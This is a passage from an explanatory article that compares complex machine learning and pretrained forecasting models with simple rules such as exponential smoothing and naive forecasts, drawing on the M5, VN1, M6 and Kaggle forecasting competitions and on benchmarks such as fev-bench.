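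For one benchmark, the organisers forecast total sales by exponential smoothing and split the result among the products. Adding two calendar variables, one for special events and one for the days when food assistance can be spent, lowered the error on the total by 25.5% but had almost no effect on single products. Part of the winner's lead over ES_bu therefore reflects extra information rather than better use of past sales. Even with the calendar variables, the smoothing method's error on the total was 0.350, well above the winner's 0.199.

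The best simple rule also depends on the level of aggregation. Total sales have a strong weekly pattern, so the seasonal naive forecast predicts them far better than simple smoothing does. For a single product in one shop, the seasonal naive forecast mostly repeats last week's random variation, and its error is 26% higher than that of simple smoothing. The plain naive forecast does badly at every level because it repeats the sales of the last known day, a Sunday, for all four weeks.

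### Was the baseline strong or were the entries weak?

Kolassa, who works at the software company SAP, thought the organisers had paid too little attention to ES_bu. He provocatively suggested reading the 7.5% as a rough prior probability that a new method will beat ES_bu. He also compared the methods' mean squared errors on each series and found that the winner beat ES_bu on 58.5% of the series, while ES_bu beat all five prize-winning entries on 19.3%.

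The second-placed entry beat ES_bu on only 6.7% of the series, and Kolassa attributes this largely to the entry's use of whole-number forecasts. If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.4, forecasting 0.4 gives a mean squared error of 0.40, while rounding the forecast to zero gives 0.56. The 6.7% figure is therefore weak evidence against the entry's underlying model.

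Kolassa thought it quite possible that many participants lost interest after a first attempt. The organisers' figures support this. Of the 5,507 teams, 2,939 submitted forecasts only in the first phase, before the last 28 days of data were released. If all 415 successful teams were among the 2,568 that submitted something in the final phase, 16% of those teams succeeded, compared with 7.5% of all teams. More than half of all teams also lost to the naive forecast, whose error was 2.6 times that of ES_bu, which is hard to explain unless many had abandoned the contest.

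But even 16% is low for people who kept working on the problem. Part of the difficulty was choosing among their own forecasts. Of the 672 teams that submitted at least one set of forecasts that would have beaten ES_bu, 257 chose a worse set for the final ranking. As Kolassa says, beating ES_bu takes more work than assembling a standard machine learning program.

His main explanation for the strength of ES_bu is that Walmart keeps prices always low and relies little on promotions, and sales without promotional peaks are easier to extrapolate. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with M5 data, which cover only one retailer. Most retailers do use promotions, so the 7.5% may overstate how well exponential smoothing would do at a chain with frequent discounts, where a model that uses the promotion calendar has a larger advantage.

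### Historical quantiles against fitted distributions

In a parallel M5 contest, the uncertainty track, entrants forecast quantiles of the same series. The organisers scored them with the pinball loss, which for a 90% quantile adds a penalty of 0.9 for each unit of sales above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit below it. The organisers' benchmarks assumed normally distributed errors, which can produce forecasts of negative or fractional sales. Kolassa therefore tested six methods better suited to counts.

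The simplest method uses the quantiles of all past sales as its forecast. If a product sold at most three units on 90% of past days, its 90% quantile is three. A second version does the same for each weekday separately. The others fit count distributions, such as the Poisson or versions with extra zeros. The table gives the scaled pinball loss, where lower is better.

| Method | Product in one shop | Average of all levels |
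|---|---|---|
| Historical quantiles by weekday | 0.310 | 0.428 |
| Historical quantiles | 0.312 | 0.443 |
| Negative binomial with extra zeros | 0.312 | 1.236 |
| Poisson with extra zeros | 0.327 | 0.798 |
| Negative binomial or similar | 0.349 | 1.872 |
| Poisson | 0.360 | 0.813 |

For single products, the historical quantiles did as well as the best fitted distribution, did 13% better than the Poisson distribution, and were competitive with the top 50 entries. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, but product sales usually vary more than this, so the Poisson's upper quantiles are too low. The much larger gaps in the last column are less informative, since Kolassa suspects numerical problems in fitting some of the distributions to large totals.

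Historical quantiles ignore recent changes in sales. The organisers' ARIMA benchmark appeared to do better than they did, even for single products, although it used an unsuitable normal distribution. Kolassa concludes that following changes over time may matter more than choosing a distribution for counts.

### The same models in other months

In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) tested similar models on the 28 days used for the final ranking and on the four 28-day periods before them. They trained a recursive and a direct LightGBM model on all product-store series together and also reran the winner's code. They compared these with a LightGBM model that forecasts sales for each of the 70 store-department pairs and divides each forecast among the products according to their sales in the previous four weeks. The table gives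 the average WRMSSE over all levels.

| Model | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 (M5 final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive LightGBM | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.660 |
| Direct LightGBM | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.510 |
| Winner's combination | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.634 | 0.518 |
| Department forecasts, divided | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.509 | 0.576 | 0.567 |

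The direct model would have won M5 with a score of 0.510, but four weeks earlier its error was 37% higher than the recursive model's. The department model beat the winner's combination in four of the five periods. Ma and Fildes concluded that this instability makes the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". The fourth-placed team had also seen its method's score vary between 0.509 and 0.656 in earlier periods, so its high final rank surprised the team.

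The instability comes mainly from the totals. On total sales, the recursive model scored 0.213 in period 4 and 0.537 in period 5, while the direct model went from 0.565 to 0.188. Ma and Fildes attribute this to correlations between the products' errors, which changed from month to month. The models were trained to reduce each product's own error, which did not control whether the errors had the same sign.

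For single products in single shops, the results were much steadier. Both LightGBM models beat a local regression on prices and the calendar by 8% to 11% in all five periods. But this regression was less accurate than ES_bu in the final period, with an error of 0.953 against 0.915. The recursive model beat ES_bu by 5% in that period. Ma and Fildes did not run ES_bu on the other periods, so it is unknown whether the winner's 22% advantage would hold in other months.

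Global models therefore have a small but apparently reliable advantage for single products. For totals, a retailer should not depend on adding up thousands of product forecasts. Ma and Fildes got their best results when they forecast the upper and lower levels with different models and then adjusted all the forecasts so that the lower levels summed to the upper ones. The average error over the five periods was 0.556, against 0.584 for the winner's combination.

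### VN1: a naive forecast in twelfth place

The VN1 contest of autumn 2024 had more than 250 participants or teams, who forecast weekly sales of about 15,000 products for 13 weeks. The data came from 46 online retailers. The organiser, the consultant Nicolas Vandeput, describes the results in the journal Foresight (2025). With forecasts f and actual sales d, the score was

score = sum of |f − d| / sum of d + |sum of (f − d)| / sum of d

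The first part measures absolute error and the second measures overall bias, so forecasts that are 20% too high everywhere score 40%. Both parts sum over all products, so bestsellers have most of the influence on the score.

| Forecast | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, seasonal ARIMA and a seasonal index | 1 | 46.4% |
| Two versions of LightGBM and seasonal Theta | 2 | 46.6% |
| LightGBM and a decomposition method | 3 | 47.6% |
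| Naive forecast, entered by a participant | 12 | 50.7% |
| Mean of the last 12 weeks | Benchmark | 80.5% |

Only eleven entries ranked above the naive forecast, and the winner's score was 8.5% lower than the naive forecast's. Evandro Cardozo da Silva, who placed twelfth, chose the naive forecast after trying several other models.

Much of the naive forecast's success came from the timing. The known sales ended on 1 January, and participants had to forecast the weeks from 8 January to 1 April. A 12-week average included the busy weeks before Christmas, so it was far too high. If a product normally sells 100 units a week but sold 200 in six of the last twelve weeks, the average is 150. When sales return to 100, the absolute error and the bias are both 50%, which add up to a score of 100%. Vandeput thinks the naive forecast would have had no such advantage if the forecasts had been made a few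 weeks later, and he advises against using it as a benchmark because it is usually too easy to beat.

However, the timing does not explain why more than 200 entrants failed to beat the last-value forecast, because they all had three years of history, including earlier Januaries. Like M5, VN1 used a single test period. Its participants also shared code during the contest, so the entries were not fully independent, and the popularity of LightGBM among the top entries is weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes would be.

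The winning combination took 262 minutes to run because of its ARIMA models, while the second-placed entry took 10 minutes and scored only 0.2 percentage points worse on accuracy.

Companies' own forecasts may be no better than the typical contest entry. In the same issue of Foresight, Paul Goodwin cites a 2013 analysis of two suppliers of consumer goods, which found that many of their forecasts were less accurate than the naive forecast. He also describes a later study of about 147,000 company forecasts, in which planners often adjusted the computer's figures for irrelevant reasons and made them significantly less accurate, especially when they raised them.

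### Retail tests in 2026

Islam and Mohammed summed the M5 sales data by month and forecast six months ahead from eight dates. They compared five pretrained neural networks with seven simple reference methods. For single products in single shops, damped exponential smoothing was the most accurate, narrowly ahead of the pretrained models TimesFM and FlowState, which may have been trained on the public M5 data. A seasonal naive forecast adjusted for recent growth came last on single products but second, behind FlowState, on the total for all shops. The test included no model trained specifically on the M5 series, such as the LightGBM models that won the contest. It therefore shows that smoothing can match pretrained models on monthly product sales, but does not show whether it can match the best global models.

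Other recent studies compare complex models mainly with each other. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2026) tested ten global models and their averages on M5 and VN1, but no local methods such as ES_bu. Averaging two or three models was nearly as accurate as averaging more, and retraining the models less often saved much computing time with little loss of accuracy. A retailer that wants a global model may therefore need far fewer than the 220 models the M5 winner used.

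Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared LightGBM with a neural network that tracks the state of each product and updates it using planned prices and promotions. Their data came from four retailers, three with records of promotions or price reductions. The plain average of the two models' forecasts had the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of dataset and level. LightGBM was better than the network on heavily promoted products in six of nine datasets, but worse on products with short histories, also in six of nine.

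They also found that global models can forecast too low for products left out of the training data. LightGBM forecast as little as two thirds of those products' actual sales, although it had their recent sales history as input. Training it without product labels, so that it could not rely on what it had learned about specific products, removed much of the problem. A local rule such as exponential smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the product's own sales.

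### What is better accuracy worth?

The M5 organisers wrote that small improvements in accuracy can considerably reduce stock, and cited three studies. Kolassa argues that none of them applies to the daily supply of supermarkets. One used monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company, another dealt with expensive aircraft parts, and the third assumed values unrealistic in retail. The organisers also concede that they could not convert the M5 gains into money because they had no data on Walmart's costs.

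Kolassa usually finds that better retail forecasts have surprisingly little effect on stock. One reason is that products are ordered in whole packs, as described earlier, so two different forecasts often lead to the same order. At the European retailer he studied, 41% of the products came in packs of twelve. In his M5 test, the 97.5% quantile of daily sales was at most twelve units in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the method, so one pack of twelve would nearly always cover a day's sales. But this compares European packs with American sales, and a delivery often has to last several days, so pack sizes may matter less than these figures suggest.

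A rough calculation with the safety stock formula from the section on medians also suggests a small saving. If the daily forecast error has a standard deviation of 2 units, stock has to cover four days, and the safety factor z is 2, the safety stock is 2 × 2 × √4 = 8 units. The winner's 3% gain over ES_bu for single products would reduce it by about a quarter of a unit. The saving remains when the retailer orders in packs, because a lower safety stock delays the next order whatever its size. But packs of twelve already add about six units to the average stock, so a quarter of a unit is hardly noticeable. Over 30,490 product-store combinations, the saving adds up to roughly 8,000 units, which the retailer would have to weigh against the cost of building and running the model.

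The gains of 20% to 50% on totals help with decisions such as staffing, transport and budgets. They do little for stock, because a shop has to order particular products rather than a department's total. Kolassa makes an exception for promotions, where accuracy matters more because they can involve far more units than a pack contains and customers are especially annoyed when an advertised product is missing. M5 had few promotions, so it could not measure this benefit.

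Contests can also score ordering decisions directly. In VN2, the successor to VN1, participants placed weekly orders that took two weeks to arrive, and paid for both lost sales and leftover stock. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, a 2026 report on the winning entry, describes a single global model and an ordering rule that accounts for these costs. Van der Haar, Sagaert and Boute (2025) trained models to predict order quantities directly for three Belgian food companies. This cut costs substantially on products with smooth sales but raised them on products with erratic or lumpy sales. For those products, forecasting sales first and then calculating the order worked better.

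## When do complex models win by a wide margin?

Complex models have beaten simple rules by the widest margins where they had useful information that the rules did not use, such as the dates of future promotions. The margin varied across six Kaggle contests. For each, Bojer and Meldgaard divided the errors of the first- and 50th-placed entries by the error of the naive or seasonal naive forecast, whichever was more accurate. The last column of the table shows how much of the winner's improvement over that forecast the 50th-placed entry achieved.

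| Contest | Forecasts | Series | Winner | 50th place | Share of winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann (2015) | Daily sales per shop | 1,115 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 96% |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | Daily sales per product and shop | About 210,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 98% |
| Walmart Stormy Weather (2015) | Daily sales per product and shop | 255 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Walmart Store Sales (2014) | Weekly sales per department and shop | 3,331 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 41% |
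| Web Traffic (2017) | Daily views per page | 145,063 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 67% |
| Recruit Restaurant (2018) | Daily visitors per restaurant | 821 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 93% |

Each contest had its own score, such as sMAPE for Web Traffic and squared percentage errors for Rossmann, so small differences between these ratios mean little. The top entries in a contest can also score very close together. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) note in *Kaggle forecasting competitions* that chance could explain the order of the top 25 in Favorita, Recruit and Stormy Weather.

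A simple model can reach a ratio of about 0.7. On a series with a constant level and independent noise, the long-run mean has half the error variance of the naive forecast, so its typical error is 1/√2, or 0.71, times as large. Four of the six winners scored between 0.70 and 0.73, and in all four contests a fairly simple method won or did nearly as well. The Stormy Weather winner fitted a smooth curve to each series and added a linear regression. An adjusted average of last year's sales came third in Walmart Store Sales, and an entry based on medians and Kalman filters came eighth in Web Traffic. A Kalman filter came 33rd in Recruit, with an error only 2.4% above the winner's.

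Averaging alone can't explain ratios as low as those for Rossmann and Favorita. For squared errors, the unpredictable share of the baseline's error is at most the square of the winner's ratio. In Rossmann that limit is 0.26², or about 7%, so at least 93% of the seasonal naive forecast's squared error was avoidable.

Favorita's ratio of 0.40 is harder to interpret. M5 had very similar data. Its winner's error for single products in single shops was 0.75 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, so the seasonal naive forecast may have done unusually badly in Favorita. Bojer and Meldgaard compared the entries only with the two naive methods, so the 60% reduction in error probably overstates the advantage over a sensible average.

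### Promotions, holidays and other known events

Rossmann, a German drugstore chain, asked entrants to forecast sales up to 48 days ahead and told them the dates of each shop's closures, promotions and holidays. The seasonal naive forecast ignores this information. Suppose a shop sells 100 units on an ordinary day and 150 during a promotion, and runs a promotion every other week. If the last known week had a promotion, the seasonal naive forecast is 150 for every day, which is 50% too high in weeks without a promotion. A rule that uses one median for promotion days and another for ordinary days would be right every day.

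The contest included a benchmark of this kind, the median of sales for the same shop, weekday, year and promotion status. The winner beat it by 31%. Depending on how Bojer and Meldgaard calculated that percentage, the median's error was 0.34 to 0.38 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. The median therefore achieved between 84% and 89% of the winner's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast. The winner's 31% is still a large gain over a sensible baseline, far more than the M4 winner's 9% over Comb.

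The winner used XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, with many inputs calculated from the data, including moving averages of sales by weekday and promotion status, and counters for the days before, during and after each holiday or promotion. Trees cannot extrapolate a trend, so he added a correction from a linear regression. Averaging several XGBoost models improved on the best single one by about 5%.

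Other entries also suggest that the events mattered most. The neural network in third place received no recent sales as inputs and relied on the shop's details, the calendar and the events. The entry in 26th place, which the winner beat by 11%, first forecast each shop with ARIMA and exponential smoothing, then used XGBoost to predict the remaining errors from inputs that included weekdays and events.

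Recruit, a Japanese company, supplied data on restaurant reservations and holidays. The test period included Golden Week, a cluster of public holidays that appeared only once in the training data. Some entrants therefore treated each holiday as a Saturday, the day before as a Friday and the day after as a Monday. Several of the best-placed teams tested this adjustment after the contest and found that it generally improved their accuracy a lot, although the winners had not used it. A simple weekday average could use the same adjustment.

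Information known in advance, such as promotions, holidays and reservations, was very useful in most of the contests that supplied it, according to Bojer and Meldgaard. Weather and economic data helped little, even though entrants had the actual values rather than forecasts. This was true even in Stormy Weather, where the task was to predict sales in the three days before and after extreme weather. Electricity demand is an exception because it depends strongly on temperature. But statistical methods won some of the electricity demand contests, so a strong outside influence does not always require machine learning.

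More recent work confirms that extra variables can help or harm. Using *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained models often lose accuracy by ignoring such variables. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a pretrained model that can use them, and compares its forecasts on the same tasks with and without them. On 11 of the 30 tasks with variables known in advance, adding the variables made the forecasts worse. The largest loss, 15%, was on an electricity series with weather data. A program that adds events automatically should therefore check on held-out data that they improve the forecasts.

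### An average that came third

The Walmart Store Sales contest of 2014 shows that a simple rule can use the calendar too. Its 690 entrants forecast sales up to 39 weeks ahead from 143 weeks of history, and errors in holiday weeks counted five times as much as others. The third-placed entry worked as follows:

1. Shift the weeks of the previous year so that holidays line up with those of the year to be forecast.
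2. Take a weighted average of last year's two nearest weeks.
3. Adjust it for the growth of the series and for warm days.

Averaging two weeks makes sense because the weeks of successive years don't cover the same dates. A week this year may share five dates with one week of last year and two with the next. If those two weeks had sales of 100 and 170, weights of 5/7 and 2/7 give a forecast of 120.

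The third-placed entry's error was 4% above the winner's and about 0.76 times the baseline's. The rule therefore achieved nearly 90% of the winner's improvement over the baseline, and more than twice the improvement of the 50th-placed entry. *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer, 2019) reports that the entries in 4th, 5th, 6th and 8th place also aligned the holidays and then used linear regression or a seasonal naive forecast adjusted for growth. The second-placed entry combined six methods, including ARIMA, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour method.

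Walmart also supplied temperatures, fuel prices, unemployment rates and price markdowns, but these did little to improve the forecasts. Sales of whole departments are smoother than sales of single products, and most of the predictable variation came from the season and the holidays, so a machine learning model had little extra information to use.

The date of the contest may also matter, because XGBoost did not yet exist and entrants had not learned to give tree models moving averages as inputs. Bojer and Meldgaard therefore consider it impossible to say whether conventional methods would still win this contest.

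### Borrowing patterns from other shops

The winner of Walmart Store Sales improved on the simple entries by learning the seasonal pattern of each department from all 45 shops. With less than three years of history, each calendar week appears only two or three times in a shop's record. If random variation is 10%, a seasonal factor averaged from three values has a typical error of about 6%. Averaging over 45 shops with the same pattern uses 135 values and reduces the typical error to about 1%, provided the errors are independent.

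Shops do not all have the same sales pattern, so the winner used singular value decomposition. For each department, he arranged the sales in a table with one row per week and one column per shop. The decomposition expresses each shop's sales as a weighted sum of up to 45 patterns over time. He discarded all but the strongest 10 to 15 as noise and rebuilt the table from those. He then forecast each cleaned series with a seasonal adjustment and exponential smoothing. This model alone would have won, although his final entry averaged it with several others.

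In the competition run by Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador, the best entrants calculated average recent sales for each shop, product and product class, and gave these averages to LightGBM or a neural network as inputs. The forecast for a product with few sales in one shop could then use its sales in other shops. The winner trained a separate model for each of the 16 days in the horizon, so that each could learn which inputs were useful that far ahead.

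Before the M5 results were known, Bojer and Meldgaard predicted that access to a hierarchy would make the gap between global and local models wider than it was in M4. The gap was wider, but the M5 data also included prices and events, so the hierarchy may not have been the cause.

### Why a global model can afford to be complex

Even simple local models need many parameters in total. Simple exponential smoothing has at least two per series, a smoothing parameter and a starting level, so 100,000 series need at least 200,000 parameters. That is at least twice as many as a global neural network with 100,000 weights.

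Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that using one model for all series does not limit the possible forecasts. A local method turns each known history into a forecast, and a collection contains a finite number of histories, so a single function can assign every history the same forecast as the local method did. Two identical histories would get the same forecast from either approach, since the history is the local method's only input.

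The proof shows that such a function exists but not that anyone can find it. It also assumes the function uses the whole history. If a global model uses only the last 12 values, it must give the same forecast for two series that share those values but differ earlier. Global models therefore need to use more past values than local ones do.

The second result concerns overfitting. Let K be the number of series, N the effective number of observations in each, and C the number of different models, or combinations of models, that a method could choose for the whole collection. Errors are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected error on new data exceeds the error on the known data by less than

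√[ (log C + log(2/δ)) / (2 × N × K) ]

A local method that chooses among c models for each of K series has C = c^K possible combinations. Because log C = K log c, the K in the bound's numerator cancels the K in its denominator, and the bound hardly improves as series are added. A global method chooses one of the same c models for all the series, so C = c and its bound shrinks as the collection grows.

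For example, with 10,000 series, 50 effective observations each, 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.26 for the local method and 0.003 for the global one. The global method would need 1,000^10,000 candidate models for its bound to match the local method's. Its candidates can therefore include models with more past values, nonlinear relationships or neural networks.

These bounds describe the worst case, so a method with a smaller bound can still forecast less accurately. They also assume that the series are independent. Sales in a retail chain rise and fall together, so 10,000 series may contain no more information than a much smaller number of independent ones. The theory therefore gives the weakest guarantee for retail data, although global models have won the largest retail contests.

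Montero-Manso and Hyndman also tested the idea on real data, the 617 monthly series from M1. A single linear model that used the last 25 values was more accurate than automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta. It had 25 parameters, or 0.04 per series, whereas automatic ARIMA had about 1,600, or 2.6 per series. However, they computed the test error for every memory length, so a forecaster would not have known in advance that 25 values were enough.

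The global model's error fell by almost 30% when its memory increased from 12 to 13 months. With 13 past values, a linear model can take last year's value for the coming month and add the change over the past year:

F(T+1) = y(T−11) + [y(T) − y(T−12)]

With 12 values it lacks y(T−12) and cannot make this adjustment. Nobody told the model that the data were monthly.

Local models fitted the known data more closely than global ones on the M1, M3, M4 and tourism collections, but their errors rose more on new data. This supports the explanation that local models overfit, rather than being too simple to describe the series. Similarity between series was not essential. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the monthly M4 series at random into ten groups and fitted a linear model to each, accuracy improved. The groups were no more uniform than the whole collection, so the improvement came from the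 extra flexibility of using ten models.

Pooling very different series can be less accurate than fitting each one separately. When all 100,000 M4 series, from yearly to hourly, were pooled and the global models used only the last 12 values, the one-step MASE was 0.93 for a linear model and 0.81 for a neural network, against 0.76 for automatic ARIMA fitted to each series. Adding the frequency and other features of each series as inputs lowered the network's error to 0.3% below ARIMA's. As a compromise, *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) trains global models on groups of series.

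Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, used simulations to study these conditions one at a time. They varied the number, length and variety of the series, and generated them with processes ranging from simple autoregressions to chaotic equations. Global neural networks and LightGBM were generally competitive when series were short, when they were mixed, or when the forecaster knew little about their patterns, and a large company often faces all three conditions.

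### Long histories with repeated cycles

A single long series can also provide enough data for a complex model. A month of hourly data has 720 observations and 30 daily cycles, while monthly data would take 60 years to collect as many observations. A common way to apply machine learning is to slide a window along the series and train the model to predict the value that follows each window. With a window of 24 hours, 720 observations give 696 training examples. A yearly series with 13 observations and a window of three years gives ten.

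Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, removed trend and seasonality from each M4 series, then applied a standard random forest to each series separately. The forest learned nothing from other series, so the test isolates the effect of each series' own history. The table gives the OWA, on which Naive2 scores 1.

| Method | Yearly | Monthly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
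| Random forest, one series at a time | 0.967 | 0.994 | 1.078 | 0.493 |
| Best statistical entry in M4 | 0.776 | 0.904 | 0.996 | 1.009 |
| M4 winner | 0.778 | 0.836 | 1.046 | 0.440 |

On hourly series, the forest had less than half the error of the best statistical entry, a version of Theta, and came close to the M4 winner. On yearly and monthly series, it was little better than Naive2. Its lead over Naive2 on hourly series is partly due to Naive2 being a weak baseline there.

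Long series alone aren't enough for a complex model to win. Some of the daily M4 series have thousands of observations, but the daily series behave much like random walks, and both the forest and the M4 winner did worse on them than repeating the last value. Old data can also be useless or harmful. The Favorita winner had 55 months of sales but used only the last one, three or five months in his models because this gave better results on held-out data. Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that the trend in sales and the short 16-day horizon made older seasons less useful.

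### Share prices in M6

Even a good model can predict little about financial returns. If a method could reliably predict which shares would rise next month, investors would buy them now and their prices would rise at once. M6 tested this on 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, in twelve rounds.

The benchmark gave each asset a 20% chance of its return falling in each fifth of the field. By construction, a fifth of the assets end up in each group, so the benchmark's ranked probability score is always 0.16, where lower is better. An entrant with no real information can only do worse on average. If all five groups are equally likely but the forecast is 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%, the expected score is 0.186, which is 16% worse than the benchmark's.

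The benchmark for the portfolios was an equal investment in all 100 assets. Makridakis and colleagues compared the 163 teams that took part from the first round with both benchmarks:

| Teams that beat the benchmark in | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 38 | 23.3% |
| Investing | 47 | 28.8% |
| Both | 11 | 6.7% |

If success in forecasting were unrelated to success in investing, 23.3% of 28.8%, or 6.7%, of the teams would be expected to beat both benchmarks, and 6.7% did. These 11 teams improved forecast accuracy by at most 2.2%. Only three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve rounds, and none beat the investment benchmark in all of them.

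Overconfidence explains part of the failure. Even for the 38 teams that beat the benchmark, outcomes given a probability above 30% occurred less often than predicted. Averaging many teams' forecasts moves extreme probabilities back towards 20%, and the average of all teams that submitted their own forecasts beat the benchmark. The teams therefore collectively had some useful information, but not much.

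As in M5, low effort may have reduced the share of successful teams. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new forecasts in every round, and 39 submitted only once. All five winners of the forecasting prizes submitted new forecasts every round, but across all teams the number of submissions was only weakly related to accuracy. Complexity did not clearly help either. Among the most accurate fifth of teams, 14 used machine learning and 12 used time series methods.

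### Where to expect a large gain

The table pairs each condition that favours complex models with a case where it helped and one where the gain was small or absent.

| Condition | Large gain | Little or no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Known future events change the outcome | Rossmann: winner 31% better than a median that already used promotions | Walmart Store Sales: markdown data added little |
| Many series share patterns that each is too short to show | M1 monthly: one 25-parameter model beat hundreds of local ones | All of M4 pooled: 0.3% better than automatic ARIMA |
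| The history contains many repeated cycles | M4 hourly: random forest halved the error of Naive2 | M4 daily: worse than the last value |
| A hierarchy links the series, and totals matter | M5 total sales: 53% better than exponential smoothing | M5 single products in one shop: 3% better |
| Much of the baseline's error is predictable | Rossmann: at least 93% of the squared error | M6: at most 2.2% better for teams that beat both benchmarks |

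These conditions often occur together, so it is rarely possible to tell from a contest which one produced the gain. The Favorita contest had promotions, a hierarchy and 210,000 related series. Bojer and Meldgaard could not separate the effects of these three because Kaggle had not released the test data.

A company can test the effects of event information and a complex model separately on its own data. It can start with the seasonal naive forecast, then align the holidays and use separate medians for promotion days, and only then try a global model. The second step shows how much the event information helps a simple rule, and the third shows how much the complex model adds. If the company skips the second step, it may credit the model with a gain that the medians could have produced.

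## Do neural networks and pretrained models now beat the simple rules?

A pretrained forecasting model is an extreme form of global model. The developer fits one large neural network to a huge collection of series, and companies then apply it to their own series without fitting anything. On a public benchmark of 100 tasks, the best three of these models had errors 30% to 36% below those of the seasonal naive forecast, and 16% to 23% below those of a good statistical combination. On long monthly series, they are about as accurate as such combinations.

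### Neural networks before pretraining

In 2018 Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared eight statistical methods with ten machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3. The statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon. Each network learned from only one short series, so the result fits the earlier explanation that complex local models overfit.

In a follow-up, Makridakis and a larger group of colleagues averaged the forecasts of many deep networks. These ensembles were more accurate than most of the statistical methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, but they needed far more computing time.

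Other researchers tested transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on a few long series. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage and colleagues showed that the naive forecast matched the published transformer results on exchange rates. These rates behave much like random walks, so a network that has learned nothing can look useful if it isn't compared with the naive forecast.

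The ranking among the networks is also unstable. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks to find good settings. Slight changes to the experiment or the error measure undermined the belief that newly published models were improving on older ones.

### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

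Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe a network with 330 million parameters, which Google trained on more than a trillion observations. These came from public datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. The parameters then stay fixed. For a new series, the program goes through these steps:

1. Rescale the series, so that it makes no difference whether it counts dozens or millions.
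2. Cut the history into patches of 32 consecutive values, and turn each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers, called a token. Add blank tokens for the future.
3. Pass all the tokens through 20 layers, most of whose work consists of taking weighted averages. Some layers update each token from earlier tokens of the same series. Others update it from tokens for the same period in related series.
4. Convert the final tokens for the future into nine quantiles for each step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and undo the rescaling. The median is the point forecast.

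The network calculates the weights in step 3 from the tokens, which is called attention. It can therefore give a large weight to last December in one series and to the latest month in another, even though the season length is not an input. Eight years of monthly data fill three patches, and two years fill only part of one. Like the median of medians, the trained model is a fixed formula that turns a history into a forecast without estimating anything for each series.

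The model can also use promotions and other events known in advance, because the tokens for these events include values from future patches. In Google's illustration, the forecast rises by about 20% on planned promotion days. Earlier TimesFM models could use only the history of the series itself.

Patches may make fast oscillations harder to capture. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* found that a version of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 values missed fast oscillations when they were combined with slower patterns, while a patch size of one captured them better. TimesFM-3 uses even longer patches, but the experiment predates it.

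Its current rivals include Amazon's Chronos-2, Datadog's Toto 2.0, Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 and the much smaller TiRex (35 million parameters). Nixtla's TimeGPT, which beat the medians on Wikipedia page views, is another.

### Results on public benchmarks

The best-known benchmark is GIFT-Eval, which has 97 test cases from seven domains. Red Hat Research Quarterly calls it the field's de facto leaderboard. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 had the best average rank of all pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. But an average rank does not show how large the lead is, and they compared TimesFM-3 only with other pretrained models.

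GIFT-Eval also divides each model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast. In a run described by Towards Data Science, the pretrained model t0-alpha scored 0.494, about half the seasonal naive error. That score measures error across the whole predicted distribution, which exaggerates the gain for someone who needs only a point forecast. On fev-bench, for example, Shchur and colleagues found that Chronos-2's error was 47% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's when they scored quantiles, but 36% lower when they scored point forecasts.

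The next table gives their point forecast results on all 100 tasks. The errors are geometric means of MASE, relative to the seasonal naive forecast. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the other models that it won.

| Method | Relative error | Win rate | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.645 | 87% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.698 | 76% | 1.9 |
| TiRex | 0.700 | 77% | 0.2 |
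| Toto 1.0 | 0.718 | 67% | 22.3 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.735 | 61% | 0.3 |
| CatBoost, trained on each task | 0.763 | 52% | 29.5 |
| Statistical ensemble | 0.836 | 48% | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 20% | 0.5 |

The ensemble takes the median forecast of four methods, a combination that came sixth in M4, so it is a strong baseline. It failed to run on four tasks. Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive score on those tasks, which raised its relative error by less than 0.01. Chronos-2's error was 23% lower than the ensemble's.

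Part of this lead comes from information that the ensemble did not use. On 42 tasks with variables such as prices or weather, using those variables lowered Chronos-2's quantile error by 10%. TiRex does not use such variables and still had an error 16% lower than the ensemble's, so the extra information cannot explain the whole lead.

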